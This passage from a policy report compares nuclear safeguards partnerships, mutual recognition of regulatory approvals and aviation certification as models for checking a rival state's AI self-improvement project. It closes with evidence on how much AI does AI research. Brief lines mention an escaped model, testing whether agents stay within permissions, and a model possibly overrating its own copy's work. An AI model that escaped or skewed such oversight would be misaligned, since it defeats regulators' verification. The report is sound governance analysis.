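| Second mixed-oxide factory | About 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 planned |

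The partnership accounts for only part of the overall 60% drop. Two large plants had shut, and the first mixed-oxide factory was not running fully. The IAEA had also been doing more than its rules required. At the German factory, the IAEA cut its visits to roughly the required number and sent one inspector to most of them. A new reviewer of AI projects would have no such surplus to cut, so it shouldn't expect to save 60% by working with national regulators.

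The later savings at the second mixed-oxide factory depended on instruments that could record the movement of fuel without anyone present. Once these were working, the IAEA planned to replace continuous inspection with visits of four or five days a month. This made the IAEA rely less on Euratom's inspectors and more on its own ability to detect tampering with the instruments.

### How the IAEA can use a visit it did not make

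For example, the fuel in a light-water reactor, the most common type, comes in long metal assemblies that inspectors can count. Used assemblies contain plutonium, but they are so radioactive that the operator must move them under water or in heavy shielded containers. It would be hard to remove one from the building without a camera recording it.

For reactors that burn ordinary uranium fuel, the IAEA and Euratom agreed on one full count of the fuel each year, three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, and extra visits when used fuel leaves the site. A single inspector from either body can make the quarterly visits. A Euratom inspector visiting alone, for example, replaces the camera unit that has been recording since the last visit and sends the old one for review.

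The IAEA now has three months of recordings from a camera that none of its staff have touched since the last visit. The seal on the camera should show whether anyone opened it and tampered with the recordings. A device on the camera also records where the inspector installed and removed it, because a genuine recording of the wrong room would be useless. Staff from both bodies then review the recordings together in Luxembourg, so Euratom cannot pass on a summary that omits part of them.

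If the camera failed or the seal was broken, the IAEA would lose its evidence for those months. It could ask for another visit, and the next full count could still reveal a missing assembly, though perhaps months late. The design also had a gap in 1995, when engineers were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems.

In this arrangement, the Euratom inspector provides labour, while the IAEA gets evidence that doesn't depend on the inspector's honesty. State A's file gave State B much less evidence of this kind, because B had no sealed recording of the 500 tests and no representative at the review.

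### What has changed since

Euratom and the IAEA have had to adapt their partnership to the IAEA's practice of evaluating each country as a whole. The IAEA finished introducing integrated safeguards, a lighter pattern of inspection, in EU countries at the beginning of 2010. *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the two bodies then revised their working arrangements for the main types of plant. In 2011 they set up a group to find ways for the IAEA to make better use of Euratom's work.

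Euratom keeps accounts for a region, while the IAEA draws conclusions about individual states. The Commission suggested that the IAEA might add a regional evaluation, or at least take regional factors into account. The Commission runs Euratom's inspectorate, so it has an interest in giving that inspectorate's work more weight. A regional evaluation could recognise that Euratom's inspectors work across borders, but the IAEA would still need to know which government was responsible if nuclear material was missing.

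Euratom also decided to adopt a quality-management system based on ISO 9001, an international standard for how organisations control their work, partly to give the IAEA more confidence in Euratom's results. Such a system can show that inspectors follow the same procedures every time, which helps against carelessness. It would do less to reassure someone who suspected the inspectors of colluding with the operator.

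The European Commission (2025) replaced its 2005 safeguards rules with a new regulation that took effect on 6 July 2025. Under the main changes described in the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), builders of complex plants must declare their designs early enough for inspectors' needs to influence the plans. Operators must give inspectors an up-to-date electronic list of items on request and control the quality of their operating records. Places with small amounts of material have lighter reporting requirements. Most of the regulation's annexes apply only from 16 October 2028, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator.

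Under the regulation, plant operators still report to the Commission, which has legal power over them and sends its own inspectors. This is what most distinguishes Euratom from a committee of national regulators. An international AI reviewer that only read what national regulators sent would be in a much weaker position.

A joint inspectorate is also hard to leave. After Britain decided to leave Euratom, it needed a new computer system to track its nuclear material, more inspectors at its national regulator and a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA, as Sudakovova describes. This difficulty makes members more reliable partners than states that could leave overnight, but a government that foresees it may refuse to join.

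### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Euratom's members were mostly allies and were building a common market. Argentina and Brazil started with weaker ties. In the 1980s, both were outside the NPT and learning to enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Their older IAEA agreements covered particular plants and materials but left the rest of their programmes without international inspection, so each had reason to wonder what the other was building.

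Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and their presidents began issuing joint statements on nuclear policy. In 1987 Brazilian officials visited Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Argentine experts visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Iperó soon afterwards. Each country had let the other see the site it might have most wanted to hide, though these visits were not inspections.

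Marco Marzo, a Brazilian officer of the agency that the two countries set up, said in *Afternoon Session*, a 1996 talk, that the governments asked their technical staff in July 1990 to write common rules for nuclear accounting. The staff expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other country, and they had heard nothing about a new agency or the IAEA. In January 1991 the two sides exchanged lists of plants and material and began trial inspections, six months before they signed a treaty.

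That treaty, signed in July 1991, created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Two commissioners from each country oversee it, and in Marzo's time Argentine and Brazilian officials took one-year turns running it. It had about 70 inspectors, half from each country, who kept their ordinary jobs and worked for ABACC when called. Each country's inspectors inspected the other country. Samples also crossed the border, so a Brazilian plant's samples went to an Argentine laboratory.

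ABACC usually tried to pair an expert in nuclear accounting with someone who designed or ran the same type of plant at home. The accountant checked the books and measurements, while the engineer was more likely to notice a pipe that didn't belong. Both had a strong reason to look carefully, since their own country would suffer if the country they were inspecting secretly built a bomb.

Brazil's navy ran a centrifuge plant on one of its bases, and ABACC began unannounced inspections there in 1995. Before each inspection, an Argentine officer told Marzo that he planned to hold it within about four weeks. Because Marzo was Brazilian, he learned nothing more until it was over. The inspectors could fly in from Buenos Aires without visas, and the navy could delay them at the gate for two hours at most.

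The operator of a plant once refused to give inspectors information they needed. ABACC's head informed the four commissioners by fax, one of them told his foreign minister, and the minister told the president. The president ordered the responsible officials to cooperate, and ABACC had the information within a week. Marzo contrasted this with the IAEA, whose Board might not meet for three months. But the appeal to the president worked because he wanted the system to succeed, and Marzo admitted he didn't know what would happen if relations worsened.

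### Why they also brought in the IAEA

On 13 December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in March 1994. The delay gave ABACC, then a new agency, time to prepare. The agreement covers all nuclear material in both countries and resembles INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement. ABACC sends inspection reports to the IAEA, which must verify ABACC's findings with its own measurements. Marzo (2025) recalled that basing the agreement on the existing common rules had made it easier to approve.

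Argentina is well placed to notice if Brazil cheats, but other countries might fear that the two would cheat together or agree to overlook each other's secrets. Those countries have less reason to worry because the IAEA also takes measurements. The same fear would arise if the United States and China alone inspected each other's AI projects, because other countries would bear some of the risk.

At first, the IAEA was reluctant to share work with ABACC. The four-party agreement required both bodies to reach independent conclusions and avoid unnecessary duplication, and Marzo found these requirements hard to reconcile. Five or six inspectors sometimes crowded into a tiny laboratory that held a few kilograms of material. The IAEA also brought its own radiation analysers from Vienna and declined to use ABACC's until its own broke down. Marzo thought the IAEA's difficult experience with Euratom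 had made it wary.

To share equipment safely, each body has to authenticate it, which means checking that a reading or seal is genuine even if someone else owned the instrument or attached the seal. Marzo suggested that the IAEA could calibrate ABACC's analysers with reference material that the IAEA brings itself. If an analyser gives the right answer for that material, the IAEA inspector has independent evidence that it works. The inspector would also have to keep the analyser in sight afterwards, in case someone altered it before the real measurement.

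ABACC's metal seals used a simpler method. Staff put a unique pattern of marks inside each seal and photographed it before an inspector attached it to a container. When the seal came back, they cut it open and compared the marks with the photograph. If someone had broken the seal and attached a copy, the marks would not match. Since the IAEA couldn't rely on ABACC's photographs alone, inspectors attached one seal from each body. In 1996 the two bodies were negotiating over electronic seals that both could read, which would make the second seal unnecessary.

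Cooperation improved later. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports about forty sets of common procedures for using equipment jointly, and says that ABACC and the IAEA agree in advance on what to buy. In 2004 ABACC developed a system for auditing plant records, which the IAEA adopted for joint audits. In 2020, despite the pandemic, ABACC carried out 114 inspections and had 805 seals and 34 cameras in use. These figures come from ABACC's own staff and show how much checking it does, but not whether it would catch a determined cheat.

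### Can ABACC stand in for the Additional Protocol?

Argentina and Brazil have used their joint inspectorate, ABACC, to resist pressure to accept the Additional Protocol. In June 2011 the dispute reached the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 46 governments that coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. The group was deciding which countries could buy technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. It settled on countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", a suitable agreement with the IAEA that includes a regional accounting system.

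Brazil's foreign ministry welcomed the result, and ABACC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) recognizes the Quadripartite Agreement as an alternative criterion* presented it as recognition of the four-party agreement. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, read it more narrowly. They argue that the phrase "pending this" signals a hope that both countries will eventually accept a protocol. In their view, the suppliers accepted that mutual inspection adds confidence beyond an ordinary safeguards agreement, but not that it matches the protocol. Goorevich chaired the group's consultative body, so he knew the negotiations firsthand.

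The IAEA's own conclusions support the narrower reading. Jonas and colleagues report that the IAEA could conclude only that declared material in Argentina and Brazil remained in peaceful use, not that all their material did, because neither country had a protocol.

ABACC's defenders can reply that it has informal ways of looking for undeclared work. Marzo said its inspectors visited an abandoned Argentine plant for extracting plutonium, although Argentina didn't have to let them in. He also thought secret work would be hard to hide because the two countries' nuclear experts all knew one another. But an outsider can't verify that his confidence is justified, and Marzo expected both countries to refuse if the IAEA asked to visit a centrifuge factory.

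The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) argues that both countries worry less about slow disarmament than about rich countries using non-proliferation to restrict access to nuclear technology. They remember American pressure on suppliers in the 1970s and 1980s. *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2010) warned that exempting the two countries would undermine efforts to make the protocol standard. Even a successful regional body can thus become a reason to refuse wider checks. The United States and China might use a joint AI inspectorate in the same way.

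### Which conditions hold between the United States and China?

Civilian government helped Argentina and Brazil because their presidents could overrule the people running sensitive plants, including the navy. This condition partly holds in the United States and China. Political leaders control the armed forces in both countries, and Xi could probably order a Chinese company to open its records. But an American president would need a legal basis to make a private company do so, and no federal law clearly gives a regulator that power over internal AI research.

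The United States and China have much weaker shared institutions than the states that created Euratom and ABACC. Euratom's members had common courts and a Commission with its own powers. Argentina and Brazil spent years on joint declarations and visits before they created ABACC. The United States and China have a dialogue and an incident channel, but no joint body that could settle a dispute over access.

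When both regional systems needed an outside inspector, the IAEA already had staff, instruments and a model agreement. No such body exists for AI self-improvement. Argentina and Brazil also had a practical reason to satisfy outsiders, because they wanted to buy technology that other countries controlled. No outside supplier has similar leverage over both the United States and China.

Secrecy is probably the biggest difference. Euratom leaves out defence material, so France could join without showing its weapons work. Argentina and Brazil had already let each other into their enrichment plants, although Brazil still guarded its centrifuges. In the United States and China, an inspector would often need to understand the research methods that a competitor would most like to copy. ABACC's practice of borrowing engineers from similar plants would be especially hard to adopt, because the Chinese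 engineer best able to examine an American AI project probably works for a company trying to catch up with it.

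## When do regulators accept each other's product approvals?

Trade gives states another reason to use each other's findings. A Chinese airline that buys an American jet needs China's regulator to agree that the jet is safe, and repeating the whole American examination could take years. Many regulators have therefore signed mutual recognition agreements, under which they accept specified test results, inspections or approvals from each other. The importing country depends heavily on how well the exporting country's regulator does its work, because these agreements don't create a joint inspectorate like Euratom or ABACC.

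### What the agreements cover

Most mutual recognition agreements do not commit a country to accepting foreign product approvals outright. Under the narrowest kind, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product, and the importing country accepts the test report but makes its own decision about the product. Under others, regulators accept each other's factory inspections.

The agreements also differ in whose rules the product must meet, though these are usually the importer's. For example, a European laboratory might test a radio against American limits on interference. American officials then accept the laboratory's measurements but still decide how much interference to allow. Under other agreements, the importer accepts the exporter's rules as equivalent to its own. The EU and the United States did this in 2004 for some ship equipment, which was easier because both had based their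 rules on the same international conventions.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* sets general terms for accepting other countries' product rules and test results. Under Article 2.7, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those rules achieve the aims of their own. Under Article 6, members must accept the results of foreign tests, inspections and certification whenever possible, even if the procedures differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those procedures give as much assurance.

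Article 6 adds that the two sides may need to consult first about the "adequate and enduring technical competence" of the bodies doing the work. ILAC, an association of organisations that accredit laboratories, quotes this condition in *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade recognises the ILAC MRA* because accreditation counts as evidence of competence. The word "enduring" matters because a good laboratory can lose its best staff or its funding, so an importer can't rely on a single check.

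In the hypothetical case, State A's regulator could easily pass a test of its competence in evaluating AI agents, even if its staff had orders to approve the national champion. Article 6 was written for trade in goods, where the usual worry is that a laboratory is careless, and it does little to address dishonesty.

The article also gives the importing country a lot of discretion, because that country has to be "satisfied". When relations are bad, it may be hard to tell whether its objection is technical or political. Ukraine, for example, brought a WTO case against Russia for suspending Ukrainian producers' certificates and refusing to issue new ones. According to a submission by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), Ukraine also complained that Russia would not accept certificates that other members of its customs union had issued to Ukrainian producers.

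### Five years to check friendly medicines regulators

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, where inspectors check things like cleanliness, record-keeping and whether each batch follows the approved recipe. They never fully implemented the agreement, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). A revised version took effect on 1 November 2017.

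The EU and the United States each assessed the other's authorities before relying on them. The EU had to assess only one American authority, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA could inspect to an equivalent level. The FDA's assessment took longer because each EU country has its own inspectors. FDA staff observed audits in which European countries examined one another's inspectorates, which let them judge both the inspectors and the auditors.

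The FDA had recognised France, Italy, Spain and several others by the day the agreement took effect, but it did not recognise Germany until June 2019. Slovakia came last, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline. If the FDA had missed that deadline, either side might have ended the agreement, although the deadline could be extended (RAPS's *Germany joins EU-US GMP mutual recognition pact*). Assessing all 28 countries took five years (Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*).

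Recognition did not always cover everything an authority inspects. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists two limits for human medicines:

- **Malta:** the FDA does not rely on its inspections of sterile drugs, biological products or highly potent drugs.
- **Slovakia:** the FDA relies only on inspections of chemically made ingredients for drugs taken by mouth, and only if the factory makes a single product.

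The agreement excludes some products, including human blood, tissues, and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. Others may be added later but had not been by June 2026, including human vaccines, medicines made from plasma, and experimental medicines for clinical trials. Veterinary medicines were added in May 2023, when the FDA recognised the authorities of 16 EU countries after a separate round of assessments. The FDA finished assessing the remaining EU countries' authorities on 29 May 2026.

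Once the EU or the United States recognises a regulator on the other side, it avoids repeating that regulator's inspections. Since July 2019, European importers have also been able to skip testing batches of human medicines that were made and tested in the United States. Since October 2025, EU authorities may also use FDA inspections of factories in third countries, case by case. But each side can still inspect in the other's territory at any time, and still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

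AI self-improvement probably has more in common with the excluded products, such as experimental medicines and gene therapies, than with ordinary tablets. These products are new, and regulators have less experience of how they go wrong. If close allies with decades of practice exclude them, rivals can't expect to start by accepting each other's findings on AI self-improvement, which is harder to assess.

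### IT security: less recognition where more is at stake

The Common Criteria are a shared method for examining the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, a national body certifies the result, and other countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept the certificate. Examinations range in depth from level 1 to level 7. At level 2, evaluators test the product and study an outline of its design. At level 4 they also look at source code, and level 7 requires mathematical proofs about the design. A higher level means the product was examined more thoroughly, but the product isn't necessarily more secure.

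Under the original arrangement of 2000, countries accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. The 2014 version lowered the general limit to level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's IT security agency. Certificates above level 2 can still be accepted if they follow a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that governments and companies wrote together for one type of product. The members wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce, which is harder when an evaluation depends on the evaluator's skill at finding weaknesses.

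A smaller group of European governments agreed to accept some certificates at higher levels, mainly for smart cards and similar devices. These governments had worked together closely on these products and could compare how their laboratories attacked them.

Governments also kept an exception for national security. A country can decline to recognise a certificate if the product will protect classified information, so it can accept a foreign certificate for an office firewall but insist on its own examination of a firewall at the defence ministry.

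The arrangement had 36 participants in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Many accept certificates but don't issue any. Britain moved to this group in 2019, when it decided that running its own certification scheme was no longer a good use of resources. A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other members watch it certify a product.

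China and Russia have both adopted the criteria as national standards, but neither belongs to the arrangement. It is evidently easier for rivals to agree on how to test a product than to believe each other's results. The United States and China may face the same problem if their AI dialogue produces common testing methods. Each would understand the other's test results better, but would still need a reason to believe them.

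### The American attempt to assess China's aviation regulator

Aviation is the best example of rivals relying on each other, because China buys American jets and also wants to sell its own. Before an airline can fly a new model, a regulator must issue a type certificate confirming that the design meets its safety rules. A foreign regulator can then do its own examination of the approved design, which is called validation.

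In 2010 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a "shadow certification" of its Chinese counterpart, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC). American officials were to watch the CAAC examine the ARJ21, a regional jet made by the state-owned company Comac, and judge whether the CAAC could do the work properly. FlightGlobal reported shortly before the programme began that if the CAAC passed, Comac could apply for an American certificate.

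The FAA aimed to assess the regulator, not to approve the jet. As FAA (2018) later explained, officials in a shadow certification observe how the other authority applies its own rules, to help decide whether the two can have an agreement. Observing gives them evidence that a finished file could not, such as whether the regulator's engineers notice a weak test and make the company repeat it. But a regulator that knows it is being watched may work harder than usual.

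The CAAC certified the ARJ21 in December 2014, and the shadow process ended in early 2015 without an American endorsement. *China-made regional jet set for delivery, but no U.S. certification* (Govindasamy and Miller, 2015) reported that tensions had grown over technical and bureaucratic issues. People close to Comac suspected that the FAA was delaying partly for political and economic reasons. The FAA replied that it had never intended to certify the ARJ21 through the shadow process, and that Comac planned a later version to meet American standards.

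Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. The CAAC may not have been ready, American officials may have been reluctant to help a competitor to Boeing, or both. An international AI reviewer would face the same suspicion if most of its staff came from one side. It would help if the reviewer published in advance what a regulator had to show, so that a regulator that failed would at least get specific reasons.

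Lee noted in *Why China’s C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe* that neither the FAA nor the EU's aviation regulator had certified the ARJ21 by early 2023. The plane could still fly in China and in some Asian, African and South American countries that recognised the Chinese certificate.

### How the 2017 procedures divide the work

Despite this failure, the FAA and the CAAC agreed in October 2017 on procedures for using each other's approvals, under a safety agreement their governments signed in 2005. AIN's *U.S., China Take Step Forward in Cert Cooperation* (2017) reported that either regulator could now ask the other to validate any category of aircraft product.

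The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) gives a CAAC finding that a Chinese wing meets an American rule "the same validity" as a finding by the FAA itself. Because the rule is American, the FAA relies on Chinese engineers' findings but not on China's view of how safe a wing should be.

How much the importing regulator is involved depends on whether a product goes through acceptance, streamlined validation or technical validation. Technical validation can be limited or full.

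| Route | Typical case | What the importing regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A minor design change, or certain replacement parts | Nothing; it doesn't receive an application |
| Streamlined validation | A design change that raises none of 15 listed safety concerns | Issues its own approval without a technical review |
| Limited technical validation | A familiar type of product that raises at least one listed concern | Examines the areas of concern |
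| Full technical validation | A type of product that the exporting side has not submitted before | Chooses what to examine, without being limited to the list |

The list of concerns includes new uses of existing technology, exemptions from the normal rules, and problems that have already appeared on similar aircraft. These are the areas where a regulator is most likely to have used its own judgement.

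The exporting regulator proposes the route, and the importing regulator has 30 working days to say whether it agrees. If they disagree, the dispute goes from local managers to division directors and then to the two heads of aircraft certification. No neutral judge can settle it, so a persistent disagreement can leave the product without approval.

For technical validation, the importing regulator writes a work plan stating which areas it will examine and in how much detail. In a limited validation, it must justify any review of a test report or similar document and get its management's approval. The exporting regulator can insist that it follow the plan. These rules protect manufacturers from open-ended questioning, but they also require an importing regulator that becomes suspicious partway through to explain why.

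A weakness of acceptance is that the importing regulator can dispute how an application was classified only if it receives the application. If State A's regulator decided that a new AI project was a minor change to an approved one, State B might never hear about it. The aviation procedures partly address this by having each regulator audit a sample of the other's approvals and findings afterwards, mostly on paper, with visits if the results look bad. For AI self-improvement, it would be safer for A to report every project, including those it thinks need no outside review.

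The FAA also lists areas where it wants more confidence in the CAAC before relying on it. For large passenger jets, the first list, FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017), covers all the rules on flight performance and electrical wiring, and most of those on engine installation and equipment. It also includes 11 sections of the rules on structural strength, but only those. For helicopters, engines and propellers, the FAA would fully examine the first Chinese application and then decide what to list.

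The FAA's general promise to rely on the CAAC therefore left the FAA free to examine much of a Chinese airliner itself. But the list of areas that the importing regulator examines can change with evidence. To remove an area, the exporting regulator must show that the importer has found few gaps in the exporter's work over time. To add one, the importer must show that the gaps are becoming more common. States earn lighter nuclear inspections in a similar way, but in aviation trust can grow in one technical area while remaining low in another.

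A reviewer of AI projects could copy this approach. It might accept A's figures for computing power after several had proved accurate, but keep repeating A's tests of whether agents stay within their permissions. Getting enough cases would be difficult. Aviation regulators handle many parts and design changes between new airliners, but a country may have only a few major AI self-improvement projects a year, each using different methods.

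Either regulator can end the procedures on 60 days' notice, although work already done under them remains valid. The procedures were still in use in January 2025, when the FAA updated its *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Type Certificate (TC)* (2025) for American manufacturers. They have lasted through years of disputes over tariffs and technology, probably because airlines and manufacturers in both countries need them.

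### Where the C919 stands in 2026

Comac's more important jet is the C919, which competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. The CAAC certified it in September 2022, and it has carried passengers in China since 2023. Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had certified it as of the latest reports in summer 2026.

Comac has concentrated on Europe. Aviation media say it has not applied to the FAA for a certificate, according to a January 2026 HK01 report, *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* ("Challenging Boeing and Airbus, Comac's C919 wins approval in European test flights"). A Chinese aviation specialist quoted in the report argued that either certificate would be enough, since EASA is as well respected as the FAA.

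EASA's own pilots have flown the C919 in Shanghai, pushing it into stalls and other extreme manoeuvres. They found "no major hardware risks", according to two unnamed sources in Chen's *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (2026). The flights are part of the third of EASA's four steps, and the sources warned that approval was not imminent. European officials have also been watching the first deep maintenance checks on C919s, which should show how the aircraft age (Chen's *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch* (2026)). In May 2025, EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said that certification could take three to six years.

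China has accepted this foreign scrutiny because Comac wants to sell the C919 abroad. A manufacturer that needs foreign buyers has a strong reason to let foreign pilots into the cockpit. Chen (2026), in *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred*, reported that an executive at the airline's parent company said Western certification would improve the jet's chances. Comac can manage without Western certification in some places, and Euronews' *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026) covered the jet's first international flight in August.

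The choice of Europe suggests that a third party can sometimes examine what a rival can't. China evidently finds EASA's scrutiny worth accepting, even though EASA also regulates Airbus and so isn't neutral. For AI self-improvement, the United States and China might each accept inspectors from third countries more easily than inspectors from the other, provided those countries had enough experts.

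### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes showed that even the most respected regulator can lose other regulators' trust. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading.

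Regulators had normally followed the country that certified an aircraft, since that country knows the most about it, but many grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. China grounded its fleet the day after the second crash, and EASA followed a day later. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March.

The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to make many of the safety findings on its behalf. This is normal practice, and under the 2017 procedures the FAA and the CAAC accept each other's delegated findings. A foreign regulator can therefore believe it is relying on the FAA when some of the evidence comes from the manufacturer's own staff. State B is in a similar position with the 500 tests that A's developer ran on its own agents.

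Boeing had also presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system, which helped the company avoid closer examination and extra pilot training. In 2019, under pressure from two crashes, the United States let an international panel review the certification and examine how its own regulator worked. The panel included members from nine foreign authorities, among them China's CAAC and Europe's EASA. It concluded that FAA staff had not fully understood MCAS, partly because information about it was scattered among separate groups.

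The FAA cleared a modified 737 MAX in November 2020. EASA examined the changes itself, flew its own tests and looked at parts of the flight controls beyond MCAS before clearing the aircraft in January 2021, with some different instructions for pilots. China's regulator, the CAAC, approved the changes in December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. The CAAC gave safety reasons, but relations with Washington were poor and the pandemic had reduced demand for aircraft, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was about safety.

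The FAA and EASA kept their recognition agreement after the crisis, but EASA examined new Boeing designs more closely. They could adjust this way because both had engineers able to do the examination themselves. If State B or an international reviewer relied on State A's findings for years and let its own experts go, it would have nobody to check those findings when it stopped trusting them.

### When America accepted Chinese vaccines

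The United States has also relied on an international assessment of Chinese products that its own regulator had not approved. From 8 November 2021, it required most foreign visitors arriving by air to be vaccinated against COVID-19. It accepted vaccines that the FDA had approved or authorised, as well as those on the WHO's emergency use list, which included Chinese vaccines.

The WHO's list included two Chinese vaccines, made by Sinopharm and Sinovac. The WHO listed them in May and June 2021, after its experts reviewed the trial data and inspected the factories. The experts also pointed out weaknesses in the evidence, such as the small number of older people in the trials. The United States could therefore use the WHO's conclusion without trusting China's medicines regulator.

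An international assessment is more useful to rivals if the assessor can turn a product down. The WHO never listed Russia's Sputnik V, so the vaccine did not count under the American rule, which ended in May 2023.

This is encouraging for an international AI reviewer, but the United States was taking a limited risk. It let people who had received these vaccines enter the country, at first only with a negative test before departure, but it did not offer the vaccines to Americans. Its officials also had practical reasons to accept the WHO's list, since many visitors from friendly countries had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the FDA had not authorised either. A government might demand much more evidence before accepting an international judgement about a rival's AI self-improvement.

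### An importer can refuse a product

In all these cases, the regulator with doubts could protect its own public by refusing the product. China could ground its airlines' 737 MAXs within a day, without American permission. Europe can keep the C919 out for as long as EASA has questions. A wrong approval in another country mostly harms people there, at least until the product crosses the border.

State B can't refuse State A's project in the same way, because it can't keep out an escaped model or the effects of a military or economic lead. B could ban A's AI products, but the model might do most of its work inside A, including building the next model.

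Comac lets European pilots fly its aircraft because it can't sell them in Europe without approval from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, so a delay hurts Comac more than EASA. With AI self-improvement, country A doesn't need country B's approval to proceed. A could send B little documentation and carry on working while B asks questions, so a delay mainly hurts B. To give A a reason to cooperate, an agreement would have to make it wait for the review or attach a penalty it would rather avoid, such as losing access to chips, customers or reciprocal inspections.

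## What would a finding on AI self-improvement rest on?

Suppose State A agrees to wait for a review and sends State B a longer file on its project. A's regulator has found that AI does about a quarter of the company's research, that progress is 1.5 times as fast as before, that the current model can't run a research project alone, that staff approve every important step, and that the company has no other project of this kind. Each of these five claims needs its own evidence.

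Companies produce nearly all the evidence on AI self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes "patchy, voluntary releases". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives one reason outsiders can't do much better on their own. Public benchmarks, the standard tests anyone can run on a released model, measure what the model can do, but not how much it speeds up the company that built it. To find that out, a regulator needs access to information inside the company.

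### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, grades its research on the research group Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic says AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where AI works without people.

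Anthropic's own models produced the 26% figure by rating Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate work done by another copy of itself, or take an optimistic progress update at face value. Human raters could disagree too, for example over whether an engineer who corrected an agent twice during a task was supervising it (AL4) or directing it closely (AL3).

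An outsider with access to the records could repeat this measurement. If B's officials picked 200 tasks at random and rated 26% of them as AI-led, sampling error would leave a range of about 20% to 32%, narrow enough to show that a company's reported 5% was too low. But they would have to pick from a complete list of tasks, and they would have to read a good deal of the company's research.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses other measures. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a person worked.

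Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of working time. Comparing this with Anthropic's 26% does not show that OpenAI had automated three times as much, because an agent's hour may be worth much more or less than a person's, and high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote. A regulator needs to make two companies count the same thing before it can compare them.

### How much faster has progress become?

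The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

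METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, and changes with the choice of models and method.

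| What goes into the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own figure in its Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with those models included | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

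METR offered two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") gives two reasons to doubt the main estimate as well: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

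It is even harder to say how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, since people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

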